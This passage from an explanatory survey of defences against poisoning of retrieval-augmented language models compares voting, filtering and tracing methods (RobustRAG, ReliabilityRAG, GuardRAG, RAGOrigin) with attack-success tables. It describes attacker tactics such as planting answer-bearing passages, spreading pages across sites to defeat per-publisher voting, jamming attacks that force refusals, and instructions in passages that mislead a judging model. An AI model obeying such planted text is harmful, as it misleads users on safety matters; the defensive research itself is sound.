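Voting also assumes that single passages can answer the question. In the Schmeichel example, one genuine passage reports that Peter Schmeichel was the World's Best Goalkeeper, and another that Kasper is his son. Neither answers the question alone, but the attacker wrote every planted passage so that it does. On HotpotQA, whose questions often need two articles, a simplified version of RobustRAG answered 5% correctly under attack in one test by Bin Munir and colleagues. It scored 53% in their smaller rerun with the same setting and 67% with the best setting. They could not explain the gap, so the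 size of the problem is unclear.

ReliabilityRAG, which Shen and colleagues proposed in 2025, checks the separate answers from each passage for contradictions. As Gao and colleagues describe it, software links every pair of passages whose answers contradict each other, then looks for the largest set of passages with no links between them. The model can then read that set together, which should help when an answer needs facts from several passages.

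In the voting example with three planted passages, the largest set consists of the five X passages and the silent one. With four planted passages, it consists of the five Y passages and the silent one, so this method fails at the same point as the plain vote. Finding the largest set also becomes very slow as the number of passages grows, so the system may have to discard some passages first.

Jiao and colleagues tested both methods against PoisonedRAG, using ten retrieved passages and Llama 2 13B. The table shows the range of attack success rates across three collections.

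| Defence | Three of ten passages planted | Five of ten passages planted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68–74% | 77–87% |
| RobustRAG | 20–33% | 62–76% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 12–18% | 30–48% |
| GuardRAG | 3–12% | 2–8% |

Both voting methods weakened sharply at five planted passages, as expected from the arithmetic. GuardRAG did not, because it finds larger groups of similar passages more easily. But the comparison comes from GuardRAG's developers and uses an attack that suits their filter. Results from rival teams can also depend on setup. In Gao and colleagues' tests with Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, ReliabilityRAG answered 9% to 12% of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 76% to 80% for the undefended system. Scores that low suggest the method and the model were badly matched.

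Voting also requires many model calls. With 50 retrieved passages, Bin Munir and colleagues counted 31 to 36 per question for RobustRAG, compared with one for the first two checks in TRIS.

### Many copies from one author

Voting treats agreement between passages as evidence, while GuardRAG treats close agreement as a sign of attack. Either can be right, depending on whether the sources are independent. If one person writes four pages denying a recall, counting each page as a vote gives that person four votes.

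The system could instead use verified source labels to give each publisher one vote. In the example with four planted passages, if one publisher wrote all four and the other passages come from six different publishers, X wins by four votes to two. An attacker can respond by spreading the pages across several sites. The promotion company that Liu and colleagues paid posted on five sites, which would have given it five votes if the system counted each site as a publisher.

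No voting method can restore evidence that the search never returned. If an attacker hides both recall notices, a single planted denial wins by one vote to none, because the shop page, the forum post and the old review do not mention the recall. If the system required a minimum number of votes before answering, the parent would receive no answer instead of a false one, which is safer if the assistant also explains that it found no official source.

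### Tracing a wrong answer

Tracing starts after the damage, when a user has reported a wrong answer. The aim is to find the passages responsible before they mislead anyone else. Zhang and colleagues built a system called RAGOrigin that needs the question, the wrong answer, the document collection and the retriever. It does not need the internals of the retriever or the language model. It has three stages:

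1. It ranks the collection by similarity to the question and divides the ranking into groups as large as the system's usual top k, five in most tests. The model answers from each group in turn, and another model checks whether it has repeated the wrong answer. The search ends when only half of the groups tested so far have produced the wrong answer.
2. It scores each passage in those groups on its similarity to the question, on how well a second model can predict the question from the passage, and on how well that model can predict the wrong answer from the passage and the question. It puts the three scores on a common scale and averages them.
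3. It sorts the passages into two clusters by their average score and identifies the higher-scoring cluster as planted.

If the first group leads to the wrong answer and the second does not, RAGOrigin examines ten passages. It looks below the top five because an attacker may have planted spare passages there. Removing only the top five would let the spares move up and cause the same error again.

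The third score in the second stage is

**G(u) = (1/n) · Σⱼ log P(rⱼ | u, q, r₁, …, rⱼ₋₁)**

where *u* is the passage, *q* is the question and *r₁* to *rₙ* are the tokens of the wrong answer. It is higher when the passage makes the wrong answer easier to predict. A genuine passage on the right subject may score well on similarity, but it should score poorly here.

Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin against nine attacks on five collections. They report that it wrongly flagged at most 3% of the genuine passages it examined and missed fewer than 1% of the planted ones. Removing the flagged passages cut attack success rates from 69–100% to 1% or less. They also report good results against three attacks designed to evade it. Tracing took about two seconds per report on a machine with eight graphics processors.

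The tests included jamming and three other attacks that cause refusals. An earlier tracing system, RAGForensics, uses a language model to judge which passages are responsible. On Natural Questions, it missed 61% of the planted passages in the jamming attack and about 80% in the other three. Zhang and colleagues think instructions inside those passages misled the model. RAGOrigin measures probabilities instead of relying on a model's stated judgment, which seems to make it less vulnerable to such instructions.

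Even with a 3% false-alarm rate, RAGOrigin could wrongly flag up to 150 genuine passages over 1,000 reports if it examined five for each report. Its third stage always produces a higher-scoring cluster, even if the model made an ordinary mistake and nobody planted anything. The operator therefore has to decide first whether an attack is likely, and a person should check the flagged passages before deleting them.

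Zhang and colleagues assume that users report wrong answers honestly. A dishonest seller could report the correct answer, "Yes, this seat has a recall", as an error. RAGOrigin can't independently check whether the answer is true, so it might trace the answer to the regulator's notice and flag the notice. An operator who automatically deleted flagged passages would then remove the evidence of the recall.

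Tracing also can't explain an answer that missed a hidden recall notice if there is no planted passage to find.

To use RAGOrigin, an operator needs the reported question and answer, and the collection and retriever roughly as they were when the answer was generated. On the web, an attacker may edit or remove the retrieved page before the operator investigates, so it is safer to store the text of the retrieved passages with each answer, along with their source, rank and version. The log should also include the query that the retriever received. Some of the logged questions are private, so the operator also has to limit who can read the logs and how long they are kept.

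### Measuring each stage

A single score may not show which stage failed, so an evaluation of any of these defences should separately report how much genuine evidence remained, how many planted passages reached the model, how often the attack succeeded, and how accurate the system was without an attack.

Jiao and colleagues planted three passages for each HotpotQA question and tested Llama 2 13B with and without the filtering steps.

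| Passages retrieved | Filter | Planted passages removed | Genuine passages removed | Attack success | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | None | None | 76% | 22% |
| 5 | Yes | 98% | 5% | 8% | 60% |
| 10 | No | None | None | 74% | 26% |
| 10 | Yes | 100% | 3% | 3% | 86% |

Attack success was similar in the two filtered systems, at 8% and 3%, but the system that retrieved ten passages answered far more questions correctly. With five passages, removing the three planted ones leaves the model with only two, which often don't contain the answer. The filter worked in both systems, and the shortage of evidence came from retrieval.

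A correct answer can also hide a filtering failure. Another question in the same study asked which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. Five planted passages named the wrong county and four genuine ones named the right county. The filter put all nine in one cluster and removed them, leaving the model with only an advertisement for apartments. The model still answered correctly, presumably from its training, so the attack was scored as a failure and the answer as correct. Only the count of remaining genuine passages reveals that the filter removed all the evidence. If the question had been about a new recall, the model could not have relied on its training for the answer.

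Success rates also need a stated denominator. Kumar and colleagues count only questions for which the search returned a planted passage, while Jiao and colleagues count every question under attack, so readers can't compare the two studies' rates directly. In Kumar and colleagues' first test, seven successes gave a rate of 10.1% because the search returned a planted passage for only 69 of the 1,000 questions. Counted over all 1,000, the rate would be 0.7%.

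Accuracy without an attack deserves particular attention because most questions are probably not under attack. In one of Gao and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, BiRD cut attack success from 87% to 8% and raised accuracy under attack from 37% to 75%. Without an attack, it lowered accuracy from 76% to 61%. If *f* is the share of questions under attack, the filter improves overall accuracy only when

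**0.38 · f > 0.15 · (1 − f)**

which requires *f* to be above about 28%. An operator might still accept the loss where an attacker's chosen answer would do much more harm than an ordinary mistake, as it could for medicines or safety recalls. For a general assistant that attackers rarely target, this filter at this setting would cause more wrong answers than it prevented.
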